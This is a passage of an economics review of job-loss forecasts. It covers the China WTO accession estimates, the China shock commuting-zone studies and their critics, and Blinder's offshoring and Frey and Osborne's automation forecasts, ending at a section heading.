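In December 1998 the US Trade Representative asked the US International Trade Commission, a federal agency, to assess how China's entry to the WTO would affect the American economy. The commission's *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999) used a general equilibrium model to estimate how the American economy would have looked in 1998 if China had already made the tariff cuts it offered in April 1999. The model kept American tariffs the same because the United States already charged Chinese goods the low rates it charged goods from most other countries.

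The Commission estimated that American exports to China would be 10.1 per cent ($2.7 billion) higher and imports from China 6.9 per cent ($4.4 billion) higher. It also estimated that American GDP would rise by $1.7 billion, or less than 0.05 per cent, and that wages would hardly change.

These figures left out most of China's other trade barriers, such as import licences and limits on foreign service companies, because the Commission lacked the data to model them. When it modelled removing some of these barriers, covering 30 per cent of China's imports, alongside a 50 per cent tariff cut, the estimated gain to American GDP doubled. It also modelled the end of American quotas on Chinese clothing in 2005, but could not estimate how many American textile and clothing jobs would disappear. It expected China's share of American clothing imports to rise by 18 percentage points to over 30 per cent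 by 2010. This forecast was reasonably good, though the actual share was nearly 40 per cent.

#### Why the deficit widened

The Commission's results meant a larger trade deficit with China, even though exports grew faster in percentage terms. The reason is that imports started from a much higher level. In 1999 the United States imported about $81 billion of goods from China and exported $13 billion. Raising each by the Commission's percentages gives:

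Imports: 6.9 per cent of $81 billion = $5.6 billion

Exports: 10.1 per cent of $13 billion = $1.3 billion

The deficit therefore grows by $4.3 billion. The Commission's own increase was $1.7 billion because it started from different trade figures. To keep the deficit unchanged, exports would have had to rise by 43 per cent.

The Clinton administration nevertheless presented the agreement as a way to reduce the deficit. Kenneth Lieberthal, an adviser to the president, said in November 1999 that the deficit would grow less than it would without the agreement, and that "over time clearly it will shrink". Clinton said exports to China already supported hundreds of thousands of American jobs and that the number could grow substantially, but his claim, like the administration's NAFTA figures, left out imports.

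### The forecast of 817,000 lost jobs

In early 2000, Robert Scott of the Economic Policy Institute, which had also opposed NAFTA, used the Commission's percentages in *The High Cost of the China-WTO Deal* to predict a net loss of 817,000 jobs by 2010. He assumed that exports would grow by 10.1 per cent and imports by 6.9 per cent every year, which would raise the deficit from $68 billion to $131 billion over eleven years. He also assumed that each $1 billion of exports created 13,000 jobs and each $1 billion of imports eliminated the same number, so the added exports would create 325,000 jobs and the added imports would eliminate 1,142,000.

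The Commission predicted a single increase in the level of trade, compared with what it would otherwise have been, but Scott treated its percentages as annual growth rates. If he had applied his own multiplier to the Commission's $1.7 billion, he would have estimated a loss of about 22,000 jobs. He also counted all growth in the deficit after 1999 as an effect of the agreement, although some of it would have happened anyway.

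Gary Hufbauer and Daniel Rosen called Scott's calculation "an absurd extrapolation of an exaggerated bilateral deficit". Scott had acknowledged in a footnote that such long-range figures could not reliably predict trade, but said they illustrated the danger.

In May 2000 the Economic Policy Institute's *China and the States* replaced the single multiplier with separate figures for 183 industries and raised the forecast to 872,091 jobs. It kept the annual growth rates, with import growth now at 6.4 per cent. It also divided the losses among the states by their share of each industry. California would lose the most jobs, 84,294, but only about 0.6 per cent of its total, compared with about 1.2 per cent in North Carolina and 1.4 per cent in Tennessee. These figures were a more useful guide to where the harm would fall than the Commission's national ones, although they were still too broad to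 show the effect on individual towns that depended on industries such as furniture.

### What happened to trade

The table compares Scott's projection with the US Census Bureau's figures for goods trade with China, in billions of dollars.

| | 1999 | Scott's projection for 2010 | Actual, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports to China | 13 | 38 | 92 |
| Imports from China | 81 | 169 | 365 |
| Deficit | 68 | 131 | 273 |

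Exports grew quickly, as the administration had predicted, rising sevenfold while imports grew four and a half times. But the deficit quadrupled, although the administration had expected it to shrink.

The Commission's estimate covered only the effect of China's tariff cuts, so actual trade can't refute it. But it was a poor guide to how much Chinese competition American factories would face, and to which factories would face it. The Commission expected output to fall by 1.9 per cent in footwear and 1.2 per cent in clothing, but by only 0.1 per cent in electronic equipment. Computers and electronics later accounted for by far the largest part of the growth in imports from developing countries.

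Scott was right that the deficit would grow, and even his exaggerated growth rates were too low. Simply extending the past trend would have predicted imports more accurately. Imports had tripled, after inflation, in the seven years to 1999, and at that pace would have reached roughly $460 billion by 2010, about a quarter more than the actual figure. Scott's import forecast was less than half the actual figure.

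Scott correctly forecast net job losses, but his figure was also lower than the 2.0 to 2.4 million that Acemoglu and colleagues later estimated for 1999 to 2011. His method was unsound because its multiplier of 13,000 jobs per $1 billion ignored rising productivity, which reduces the number of workers needed to make $1 billion of goods, and the offsetting jobs that Arnold had pointed to in the NAFTA debate. Applying the multiplier to the actual rise in the deficit gives about 2.7 million jobs, which is close to the later estimates but doesn't correct for these omissions. Scott also expected China to devalue its currency, as Mexico had, but the yuan rose by about a quarter against the dollar between 2005 and 2010.

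### What Krugman thought economists had missed

By 2008 Krugman doubted the consensus he had helped create. Manufactured imports from developing countries had roughly doubled as a share of the American economy since the early 1990s, and China's wages were much lower than those of earlier exporters. Yet factor-content calculations showed almost no additional harm to less-educated workers.

Krugman thought the method for estimating trade's effect on inequality was failing because different countries now handled different stages of production. American statistics classed computers as a high-skill industry because American computer companies employed many engineers. A calculation based on those companies therefore counted a Chinese computer as the work of engineers, even if Chinese workers had only assembled it from Japanese and American parts. Assembly and testing made up less than 3 per cent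 of the cost of an iPod's parts and labour. Krugman concluded that trade had probably increased inequality but that the available data could not show by how much. Katz still thought the effect was modest, at no more than 15 to 19 per cent of the rise in the college wage premium since 1980.

Krugman (2019), in *What Economists (Including Me) Got Wrong About Globalization*, put more emphasis on speed and place. He wrote that economists had studied trade's effects on broad groups, such as everyone without a degree, and paid too little attention to workers in particular industries and towns. He called this "a major mistake" and said he shared the blame. Economists' models also left out trade deficits. He estimated that the growing deficit explained more than half of the 20 per cent fall in manufacturing employment between 1997 and 2005. Thomas, in *Paul Krugman*, describes a lecture in which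 Krugman said that spending on Chinese goods had risen from 1 to 3 per cent of GDP within a few years, and that this was far more disruptive than a slow rise to the same level.

Krugman's partial excuse was that nobody in the mid-1990s could have known how much trade would grow. This is hard to accept in full, because in 1996 Lawrence and Evans had modelled a fivefold increase, and by Krugman's own figures imports from developing countries reached about that level by 2006. They wrongly assumed balanced trade and quick re-employment, and could have questioned both assumptions without knowing how fast China would grow.

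#### DeLong's reply

The economist Brad DeLong had objected to an earlier version of this account in Equitable Growth's *Globalization* (2018). He argued that factory work's share of American employment had been falling steadily for decades, mostly because of technology. The dollars Chinese exporters earned eventually came back to the United States as loans and investment, which paid for construction and other work. He thought that until 2008 this created jobs for much the same kinds of people as the factories had employed. He saw the financial crisis and the government's weak response to it as the larger failure, since open trade needs full employment to work well.

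DeLong's argument helps explain why national employment held up before 2008. It explains less about towns that lost a factory while the building boom was elsewhere, and DeLong accepted that some places suffered large and lasting losses. He said this was not a new discovery, because anyone who had driven through the old textile towns of Lowell or Fall River in Massachusetts could see such losses. If he was right, economists had even less reason to leave them out of their forecasts.

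### Why imports grew so fast

The Commission had been asked mainly about tariffs, but much of the growth in imports came from changes inside China. The government privatised state companies, let more firms trade directly with foreigners and opened the country to imported parts and machinery. Average Chinese tariffs fell from over 30 per cent in the 1990s to less than 9 per cent in 2006. The Commission's model included the benefit of cheaper parts to Chinese exporters, but not most of the other reforms or the rise in productivity that came with them.

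It also left out a change in American policy. Since 1980 the United States had charged China its normal low tariffs under a temporary arrangement, which Congress could try to end every year in the 1990s. If it had succeeded, tariffs on many Chinese goods would have risen to more than 30 per cent. In 2000 Congress voted to grant China permanent normal trade relations, which took effect after China joined the WTO. The tariff rates stayed the same, so the vote changed nothing in the model. But an American retailer deciding whether to drop a supplier at home and build up one in China no longer had to worry that Congress would make the investment worthless.

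Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that imports rose more and American employment fell more in industries where this threat had been greatest. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that supports free trade, reports estimates that lower uncertainty explains roughly a third of the rise in China's exports to the United States during the 2000s, and that China's own reforms explain the rest. The split is approximate because some of those reforms were conditions of joining the WTO, and they happened at about the same time as the drop in uncertainty.

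Other economists think the vote mattered less. Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian estimated that the chance of China losing its normal tariffs averaged only 5.5 per cent a year between 1990 and 2001, and was 1.4 per cent by the end. A 1.4 per cent chance of a 30-percentage-point increase is equivalent to an expected increase of only 0.4 points. They also found that the annual votes temporarily raised imports, because companies brought goods in early in case tariffs went up. Imports from China had already grown more than sixfold in the decade before the vote.

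Even a small risk can discourage a company from making an investment it cannot reverse, so the vote could still have mattered despite the low probability. The differences Pierce and Schott found between industries are also hard to explain if the threat was irrelevant. But if most of the growth came from China's reforms, rejecting permanent trade relations would have prevented only part of it, especially since China could have joined the WTO anyway.

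## The China shock: where jobs were lost and how slowly places recovered

Economists who expected little lasting harm from Chinese imports mostly assumed that displaced workers would soon find comparable work in another industry or place. In many trade models, workers could change jobs freely, so a factory closing had no lasting effect on its town. This was a simplification, but there was evidence that American workers did move.

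### How American states had recovered before

In *Regional Evolutions*, Blanchard and Katz (1992) studied what had happened to US states that gained or lost jobs over the previous 40 years. They began with Massachusetts, where unemployment rose from 3.2 per cent in 1987, well below the national rate, to 9.0 per cent in 1991, more than two points above the national rate that year. They wanted to know how long such slumps usually lasted.

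"Regional Evolutions", a 1992 paper by Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz, compared each US state with the national average and estimated what normally followed an unexpected fall in employment. Unemployment rose and some people stopped looking for work, but both effects disappeared after about five to seven years. Wages took about ten years to return to normal. The lost jobs did not come back. A 1 per cent fall in employment typically grew to about 1.7 per cent after four years and then settled at about 1.5 per cent. Unemployment fell back to normal because workers left the state.

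This was good news for workers but not for the places they left. The evidence was also weaker than it seemed, because Blanchard and Katz inferred migration from the part of the fall in employment that unemployment and participation could not account for, rather than observing it directly. Dao, Furceri and Loungani (2017), in *Regional Labor Market Adjustment in the United States*, added population and migration data and found that people moved between states less readily than Blanchard and Katz had estimated, and that this response had been weakening since the early 1990s. Blanchard and Katz also averaged over every kind of slump in whole states, which are much larger than most local labour markets, so their results may not show what happens to a town when its main industry shrinks permanently.

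Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Places versus people* that economists had other warnings before China joined the WTO. A 1993 study found that workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn permanently less than similar workers who had not. By 2000 there was also evidence that less-educated people, who held most factory jobs, were unlikely to move away after a local downturn.

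### Measuring how hard imports hit each place

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, tested the assumption by comparing 722 commuting zones, which cover the whole US mainland. They calculated each zone's exposure to Chinese imports with this formula:

exposure of zone i = sum over all industries j of (L_ij / L_j) × (ΔM_j / L_i)

Here L_ij is the number of workers in industry j in the zone, L_j is the number in that industry nationwide, ΔM_j is the growth in US imports of the industry's products from China, and L_i is the total number of workers in the zone.

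Suppose imports of Chinese furniture grow by $10 billion, and a zone has 2 per cent of the country's furniture workers. The formula assigns $200 million of those imports to the zone. If 100,000 people work there, its exposure is $2,000 per worker. The imports count wherever the furniture is sold, because a Chinese chair on sale in Texas competes with one made in North Carolina. A zone of the same size whose factories make only aircraft parts has almost no exposure, because China exported few of them. Economists call this a shift-share measure because it multiplies each place's share of an industry by a national shift, here the growth in imports.

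In the median zone, exposure grew by $890 per worker in the 1990s and at a rate of $2,110 per worker per decade from 2000 to 2007. Exposure grew about twice as much in a zone at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th. Less than a quarter of the variation came from how much manufacturing a zone had, and the rest came from what its factories made. Among the 40 largest zones, San Jose in California and Providence in Rhode Island were the most exposed, while Washington, New Orleans and Orlando were the least.

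#### Separating Chinese supply from American demand

Imports also grow when Americans buy more. During a housing boom, they buy more furniture, both imported and American-made, so imports and American furniture jobs rise together. Simply comparing the two would then make imports look less harmful to jobs than they are.

To avoid this, Autor and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that predicts import growth but should have no other connection with American jobs. They chose the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If sales of Chinese furniture also soar in Germany and Japan, the cause is probably in China rather than an American housing boom. They put these exports into the same formula, using each zone's employment ten years earlier, and based their estimates only on the part of American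 exposure that the result predicted.

Using the instrument more than tripled the estimated effect. An extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade was associated with a fall in the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing of 0.17 percentage points without the instrument and 0.60 points with it. Some of the difference came from errors in measuring local employment.

The instrument would be misleading if rich countries had all experienced the same booms in demand, or if new technology had weakened the same industries in all of them. Autor and colleagues checked for shared booms by leaving out industries in which they were likely. The estimate fell slightly, to 0.57 points, without steel, glass and cement, and rose to 0.68 without computers. They could not rule out that technology had weakened the same industries everywhere.

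#### Was manufacturing already declining?

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, points out that manufacturing's share of employment has been falling throughout the rich world for about 70 years. Between 1994 and 2019 it fell by 36 per cent in the United States, 34 per cent in Canada and Denmark, and 49 per cent in Australia. This suggests that American factories would have lost many jobs even without Chinese competition. But it doesn't show that the competition was harmless, because the other countries also imported more from China.

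A general decline in manufacturing cannot explain why some zones lost more jobs than others, unless the zones more exposed to Chinese competition were already doing worse. Autor and colleagues tested for this by comparing each zone's later exposure with its change in manufacturing employment between 1970 and 1990. They found no significant relationship over the two decades combined. In the 1970s, manufacturing employment fared better in the zones that later faced the most Chinese competition.

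The test does not rule out a new cause that appeared in the 1990s, such as faster automation. Autor and colleagues partly addressed this by controlling for the share of each zone's workers in routine jobs, which computers can most easily take over. Zones with a larger share of these jobs lost more manufacturing employment, but the estimated effect of imports hardly changed.

### What happened in exposed places

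Autor and colleagues compared a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. Between 2000 and 2007, the number of manufacturing workers fell by 4.5 per cent more in the more exposed zone. The share of working-age people with a job fell by 0.8 percentage points more, and average weekly earnings grew by 0.8 per cent less. The population did not change significantly, so the migration Blanchard and Katz described had not relieved these places by 2007.

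Some people left the labour force with government support. In dollars per person, federal disability insurance payments rose more than thirty times as much as trade adjustment assistance payments. Most people who go on disability insurance stay on it until they retire or die, so the rise suggests that many did not expect to work again.

In *You Autor Know* (First World Problems, 2025), Scott Winship of AEI argued that the effects were modest even if these estimates are right. He compared two hypothetical zones that each had 200,000 working-age people in 2000, 20,000 of them in manufacturing. By 2007, a zone at the 90th percentile of exposure would have about 2,700 fewer manufacturing workers than one at the 10th. That is one in seven of the manufacturing workers it had in 2000, but only 14 of every 1,000 working-age people. A zone at the median would have 900 fewer than one at the 10th percentile.

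Winship's arithmetic is a useful correction to the idea that Chinese imports emptied most industrial towns. But a commuting zone can contain several counties, so a job loss that is small for the whole zone can still mean that one of its towns has lost its largest employer.

### From local losses to a national total

To estimate the national loss, Autor and colleagues multiplied their local estimate by the average growth in exposure, which was $1,839 per worker from 2000 to 2007:

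1.839 × 0.596 = 1.10 percentage points

The share of working-age Americans employed in manufacturing fell by 2.00 points in those years, so this would make Chinese imports responsible for 55 per cent of the fall. Autor and colleagues cut the figure by about half because they estimated that Chinese supply explained only 48 per cent of the variation in import growth. They concluded that Chinese competition had eliminated 548,000 manufacturing jobs in the 1990s and another 982,000 from 2000 to 2007.

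The better-known estimate of 2.0 to 2.4 million lost jobs covers the whole US economy from 1999 to 2011. *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) builds this estimate in stages.

| What the estimate covers | Jobs lost, 1999–2011 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing industries, direct competition only | 560,000 |
| Manufacturing, including effects through supply chains | 985,000 |
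| Whole economy, including effects through supply chains | 1.98 million |
| Whole economy, from comparing commuting zones | 2.4 million |

For the first three figures, they compared industries instead of places and found that employment shrank more in industries that faced more Chinese competition. They then used input-output tables to add losses among suppliers. American mines that produce minerals for chemicals and fertiliser, for example, sell 74 per cent of their output to manufacturers, so they lose business when factories close.

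The last figure comes from a separate comparison of commuting zones. It accounts for displaced workers finding other jobs and spending less, but only for effects within the same zone. Acemoglu and colleagues expected to find more hiring in local industries that did not compete with China, but the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

#### Losses that do not add up

Winship mainly objects that these methods, like the county estimates for NAFTA, measure only losses in some places relative to others and cannot give a national total. Cheap Chinese parts may have reduced costs for factories throughout the country, and cheaper consumer goods left households with more money to spend on other things.

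Suppose imports reduced the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.1 percentage points in the average zone, compared with a zone that had no exposure. If cheaper parts also raised that share by 0.5 points everywhere, the national fall would be 0.6 points. The comparison between zones would still give 1.1 points, because the gain from cheaper parts is the same in every zone.

Autor and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that their national figure assumed that job gains elsewhere did not offset the losses. They thought this was reasonable because the United States imported $330 billion of goods from China in 2007 and exported only $57 billion, so export industries were not creating enough work to make up for the losses. Acemoglu and colleagues went further and called their industry-based estimate "a conservative lower bound", since local cuts in spending seemed to outweigh local hiring.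 That claim is too strong because their data could show little hiring within the same zone, but not whether businesses elsewhere in the country had expanded.

#### Exports and other suppliers

Michael Strain, also of AEI, put more weight on exports in National Review's *Learning the Right Lessons from the “China Shock”* (2024). He cited work by Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma and Yuan Xu, who had extended Acemoglu and colleagues' method to include exports. Strain wrote that export jobs had "fully offset" the losses. They did from 1991 to 2011, with a net gain of 379,000 jobs. But from 1999 to 2011, when Chinese competition was most intense, imports eliminated 533,000 jobs and exports added 411,000, a net loss of 122,000. The figures count exports to all countries, so they do not show the effect of trade with China alone.

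In 2025, Autor and colleagues replied that such gains were hard to reconcile with the large fall in manufacturing employment. The reply is not decisive, because factories could have cut jobs for other reasons while trade prevented an even larger fall.

Winship also argued that some of the job losses economists attribute to China might have happened even if China had not expanded its exports. American shops might have bought more from Vietnam and other poor countries, and manufacturers might have automated faster to keep their prices down. Nobody has measured how many jobs would have been lost this way, but using these estimates to predict how many jobs a tariff on one country would save could give too high a number.

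#### Smaller estimates

According to Winship's survey, other economists who changed details of the method usually found smaller effects. Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel estimated an effect on manufacturing 55 per cent smaller than the 2013 estimate. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues corrected the classification of industries and used only years in which the government carried out its full economic census. Their estimate for 1997 to 2007 was 58 per cent lower.

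Adam Jakubik and Victor Stolzenburg counted only the value that China had added to each product. The usual measure counts the whole price of a Chinese phone as Chinese competition, even if the phone contains American components. With this correction, the gap in manufacturing jobs between a more exposed zone and a less exposed one was 55 per cent smaller. A few researchers found no loss of manufacturing jobs, although their estimates were imprecise.

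Reducing the 2013 total by 55 per cent would lower the estimate of manufacturing jobs lost between 1990 and 2007 from 1.53 million to about 690,000. *The China Shock*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reports "little consensus" on the effects. Economists disagree much more about the national total than about whether exposed places lost manufacturing jobs compared with others.

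### Why a small national loss can be a large local one

Strain compared the estimated losses with normal turnover. Acemoglu and colleagues' estimate of 2.4 million lost jobs works out at about 200,000 a year, while five million American workers leave their employers in a typical month. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a net loss and the second counts everyone who leaves, most of whom chose to go or soon start another job. Still, 2.4 million jobs is less than 2 per cent of American employment, so a forecaster who predicted a small national effect was not far wrong.

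The same national loss can be easy or very hard to absorb, depending on where it falls. Suppose a country has 130 million jobs and loses 1 million of them:

Spread evenly: 1 million ÷ 130 million = 0.8 per cent of jobs in every place

All in places with a tenth of employment: 1 million ÷ 13 million = 7.7 per cent of jobs in those places

For comparison, American employment fell by about 6 per cent in the recession that began in 2007. In a town of 10,000 jobs, a worker who loses one competes with about 80 others if the loss is spread evenly, but with 770 if it is concentrated. In the concentrated case, shops and restaurants that might have hired some of them are also losing customers. A model with only one national labour market gives the same result in both cases.

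Job losses from Chinese imports were less concentrated than in the second case, because almost every zone had some exposure. But they were much closer to that case than the forecasts of the 1990s implied, because most of those forecasts did not distinguish between places.

### Still behind in 2019

Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, so later data can show whether exposed places then recovered. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that in 2019 these places still had lower manufacturing employment, a smaller share of people in work and lower income per person than they would have had with less exposure. They estimated that import competition had reduced the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points since 2000, 55 per cent of the total fall. Winship's objection to national totals applies to this estimate too.

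On Blanchard and Katz's timetable, unemployment and labor force participation should have returned to normal by about 2017, even if the last job losses came in 2010. In a published response, *Comments and Discussion*, Bertrand (2021) noted that the expected move to places with better opportunities had largely not happened.

The recession of 2007 to 2009 may have delayed recovery. Unemployment reached 10 per cent, and at one point there were six unemployed people for every vacancy. Strain argues that this made the China shock worse than a similar loss of jobs would have been in a stronger economy. This is plausible, but employment in exposed places was already falling behind before 2007, when national unemployment was low.

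#### The gains to buyers

Cheaper goods benefited everyone who bought them, including people in exposed places. Job figures leave out this benefit, which is the strongest argument that trade with China was worthwhile overall. In their 2021 study, Dorn and his co-authors added it to the change in each commuting zone's income. Even with high estimates of the benefit, average real income appeared to have fallen in a substantial fraction of zones.

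Income differences between zones were also much larger than standard trade models predicted, even where the models correctly predicted that the country as a whole would gain. The decline of American coal mining since the 1980s hurt mining areas in similar ways, although the size of the effects differed.

### Places recovered before people did

Employment figures for a place cannot show what happened to the people who originally worked there. New workers can fill new jobs while those who lost the old ones remain worse off, as happened with the telephone operators of the 1920s. In their 2025 study, Autor and colleagues separated the effects on places from the effects on workers by using US Census Bureau records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019.

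The table shows their results for a zone one standard deviation (a measure of spread) more exposed than average. It gives the change in jobs since 2000, compared with an average zone, for every 100,000 working-age residents in 2000.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −800 | −1,400 |
| Other jobs | +500 | +3,500 |
| All jobs | −300 | +2,100 |

Places exposed to Chinese imports had more than replaced their lost jobs by 2019, although almost all of the recovery came after 2010. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the others were in shops, restaurants and hotels. These industries generally pay similar workers less than manufacturing does. About 62 per cent of the net gain was in jobs that would have ranked in the bottom third of earnings in 2000.

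The share of working-age people with a job was 1.4 percentage points lower in 2010 and still about 1 point lower in 2019, because the population had grown faster than employment. The 2019 estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

The later growth in the working-age population of exposed zones was not just the continuation of an old trend. When Autor and colleagues allowed for each zone's earlier population growth and age structure, their estimate of the extra growth fell from about 5 per cent to 3 per cent. The number of 18- to 24-year-olds in exposed zones had also dropped sharply in the first five or six years after China joined the WTO, before it began to rise.

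#### A dispute about services

Some critics had already argued that service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs. Winship cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that job gains outside manufacturing more than offset the losses within exposed zones. Zhi Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion and attributed the gains mainly to cheaper supplies, such as computers and office equipment, for businesses outside manufacturing. Ildikó Magyari found that some American firms more exposed to Chinese competition even increased manufacturing employment, because they used the savings from cheaper imports to expand in products that China did not threaten.

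The two sides agree that by 2019 as many other jobs had been created as were lost. They still disagree about the years before 2010. Autor and colleagues found that growth in other sectors made up for only about 60 per cent of the manufacturing losses in that period. A firm that closes a factory in one town and opens an office in another may employ as many people as before, but the factory workers do not necessarily get the new jobs.

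#### Who got the new jobs

Most of the new jobs went to people who had not been working in these places in 2000. Many were too young to work then, and others were immigrants who took their first recorded American job there. Women, college graduates, US-born Hispanic workers and Asian immigrants gained the most. US-born white and black workers without a degree suffered nearly all of the net losses.

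Autor and colleagues also followed people who were working in manufacturing in 2000. In zones one standard deviation more exposed, the share of these workers with any job was almost 1 percentage point lower by 2010. Most of this gap had closed by 2019, but many were doing different work. Compared with similar workers elsewhere, they were 1.2 points less likely to work in local manufacturing and 2.5 points more likely to work in another local industry, often one that paid less. Workers who had earned the least to begin with had the most trouble getting back into work.

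These averages include manufacturing workers who never lost their jobs, so the effect on those who did was probably much larger. These workers' records also leave out some losses, because much of the fall in manufacturing employment came from factories hiring fewer young people, mainly white men without degrees, who might otherwise have spent their careers there.

#### Why people stayed

The manufacturing workers were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to be working in another commuting zone in 2019. Most economists had expected the opposite. Migration did reduce the workforce in exposed places, but mainly because fewer people moved in from other parts of the country.

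Autor and colleagues suggest several reasons why people stayed. Moving costs money, and people who leave lose the help of family and friends. House prices fall in a struggling town, which makes it cheaper to stay and harder to afford a home elsewhere. The places where a furniture worker could most easily find similar work were often facing Chinese competition too. The study cannot show which of these reasons mattered most, so forecasters cannot use it to predict whether workers would move after a different kind of shock.

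### Tests in other countries

Imports from China also rose sharply in other rich countries, but the effects on jobs varied. The United States and Britain lost many manufacturing jobs and had little export growth to offset them. Germany and Switzerland, which sold much more to China, lost fewer. In Japan, places whose industries faced the largest growth in Chinese imports gained jobs, because many of the imports were parts that Japanese factories used. These differences support the critics' point that exports and cheap parts can offset losses, but they also suggest that the offset was small in the United States.

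Brazil provides a better test of how quickly regions adjust, because its government made one large cut in tariffs, from an average of about 30 per cent in 1990 to 13 per cent by 1995, and then stopped. In *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (2017), Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak compared regions whose industries had lost the most protection with those where they had lost the least, and followed them until 2010.

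The gap between regions grew over time, although the standard theory assumed that workers and firms would move in ways that narrowed it. The effect on earnings in formal jobs (those registered with the government) was three times as large after 20 years as after 10. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak concluded that too few workers had left the harder-hit regions, while firms had gradually shifted new investment elsewhere. As firms left, the remaining ones lost nearby suppliers and customers, which gave them less reason to stay.

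In later work they found that many people who could not find formal jobs eventually took informal ones, which lack legal protections. Places adjusted differently in the United States and Brazil, but in both countries the number of people at work was a poor guide to whether displaced workers had recovered. In Brazil, an economist who checked the forecasts after ten years would also have missed most of the eventual effect on earnings.

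## Offshoring, robots and machine-learning job forecasts, 2006 to 2022

While Chinese imports were closing American factories, some economists began to ask whether office work would go abroad next. Fast internet connections let a company in India answer an American firm's telephones or write its software. In 2006 Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote that offshoring (moving jobs to other countries) might become a new industrial revolution. He guessed that employers could move 42 to 56 million American jobs abroad, or 30 to 40 per cent of the total.

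That guess was based on classifying whole industries as safe or unsafe. A year later, in *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2007) classified occupations instead, because one industry can include both kinds of job. The health industry, for example, employs nurses, who have to be with their patients, as well as medical records typists, who can work away from them.

### How Blinder scored occupations

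Blinder and a research assistant scored each of 817 occupations from 0 to 100, using O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. They asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States, whether the worker had to be near colleagues, and whether the whole workplace could move.

| Could the work move abroad? | Examples | Score | Jobs in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
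| Yes, one worker at a time | Programmers, data entry keyers | 76–100 | 8.2 million |
| Yes, if the whole workplace moved | Most factory workers | 51–75 | 20.7 million |
| Probably not, because the workplace had to stay | Shipping clerks | 26–50 | 8.8 million |
| No, because the worker had to be there | Dentists, child-care workers | 0–25 | 92.6 million |

The top two rows make up 22 per cent of jobs, and the top three make up 29 per cent. Blinder thought the share of jobs exposed to offshoring was probably in the upper half of that range. He was looking ahead "a decade or two", but he wrote, "I make no estimate of how many jobs will actually be offshored."

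Blinder's scores were opinions, so he hired a human resources professional to score the occupations independently. He reported that the two of them agreed on whether a job could move offshore at all in 587 of 799 cases, or 73 per cent. Among the 202 occupations that both considered movable, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.38. The estimated national total was more stable than the list of occupations behind it. In *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, Blinder and Krueger (2009) surveyed households about their work, and every measure they tried again put the share of offshorable jobs at roughly 25 per cent.

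Blinder's one suggestion about actual employment was that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected. His offshorability scores had almost no correlation with the Bureau's growth projections for each occupation.

#### Ozimek's check

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's scores to census data on 414 occupations and found no relationship with job growth over roughly the following decade. But working from home had increased most in the occupations that Blinder had considered easiest to move abroad. Blinder seems to have been right about which work people could do remotely, but employers mostly gave it to Americans working from home. Ozimek worked for Upwork, a website through which businesses hire remote workers, so the finding suited his employer, but the data were public and the result held in several versions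 of the analysis.

The comparison does not show how many jobs there would have been without offshoring. Demand for software grew so fast that American firms could send a lot of programming to India and still hire more people at home. The number of computer programmers, whom Blinder had scored at 100, fell from 389,000 in 2004 to about 120,000 by 2023. Over the same period, the number of software developers, whom he had scored at 74, roughly doubled to more than 1.6 million. Some of this shift reflects changes in job titles, and some programmers became developers, but those who could not may have lost a good deal.

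Job growth is also weak evidence about Blinder's larger worry. As Ozimek notes, Blinder had warned that tens of millions more workers would begin to feel "an element of job insecurity". Blinder estimated that people in the most offshorable jobs already earned about 14 per cent less in 2004 than others with similar education, and employment figures cannot show whether that gap widened.

### How Frey and Osborne got 47 per cent

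Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University adapted Blinder's approach to study automation. Like him, they judged occupations by reading the O*NET descriptions, but they did so for only a tenth of the occupations. For the rest, they used a classifier, a program that learns to sort things from examples.

Frey and Osborne began *The Future of Employment* (2013) by labelling 70 occupations at a workshop with machine-learning researchers. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do every task in the job, assuming enough data was available, and a 0 if it could not. They chose occupations they felt confident about, and gave 37 of them a 1.

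They then took nine O*NET ratings for things that they thought machines did badly. Three measured dexterity and work in cramped spaces, two measured originality and knowledge of the arts, and four measured skills with other people, such as persuading or caring for them. From the 70 examples, the classifier learned how these ratings were related to the labels. It gives any other occupation a score, f, which depends most on the labels of occupations with similar ratings, and converts the score to a probability:

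probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a score of 2 gives 88 per cent, and a score of −2 gives 12 per cent. An occupation that resembled none of the 70 would get a probability near 50 per cent.

To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations and used it to predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the classifier scored the first higher about 89 per cent of the time. This is a good result, but the test measured only how well the classifier reproduced the researchers' opinions. If the researchers were wrong about what machines could do, their mistakes would carry over to hundreds of other occupations even if the classifier was accurate.

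Finally, Frey and Osborne used the classifier to calculate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in their data, which covered 138 million American jobs. They called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70 per cent. These occupations employed 47 per cent of workers, or about 65 million people. Another 19 per cent were at medium risk and 33 per cent at low risk.

#### The cut-off and the labels

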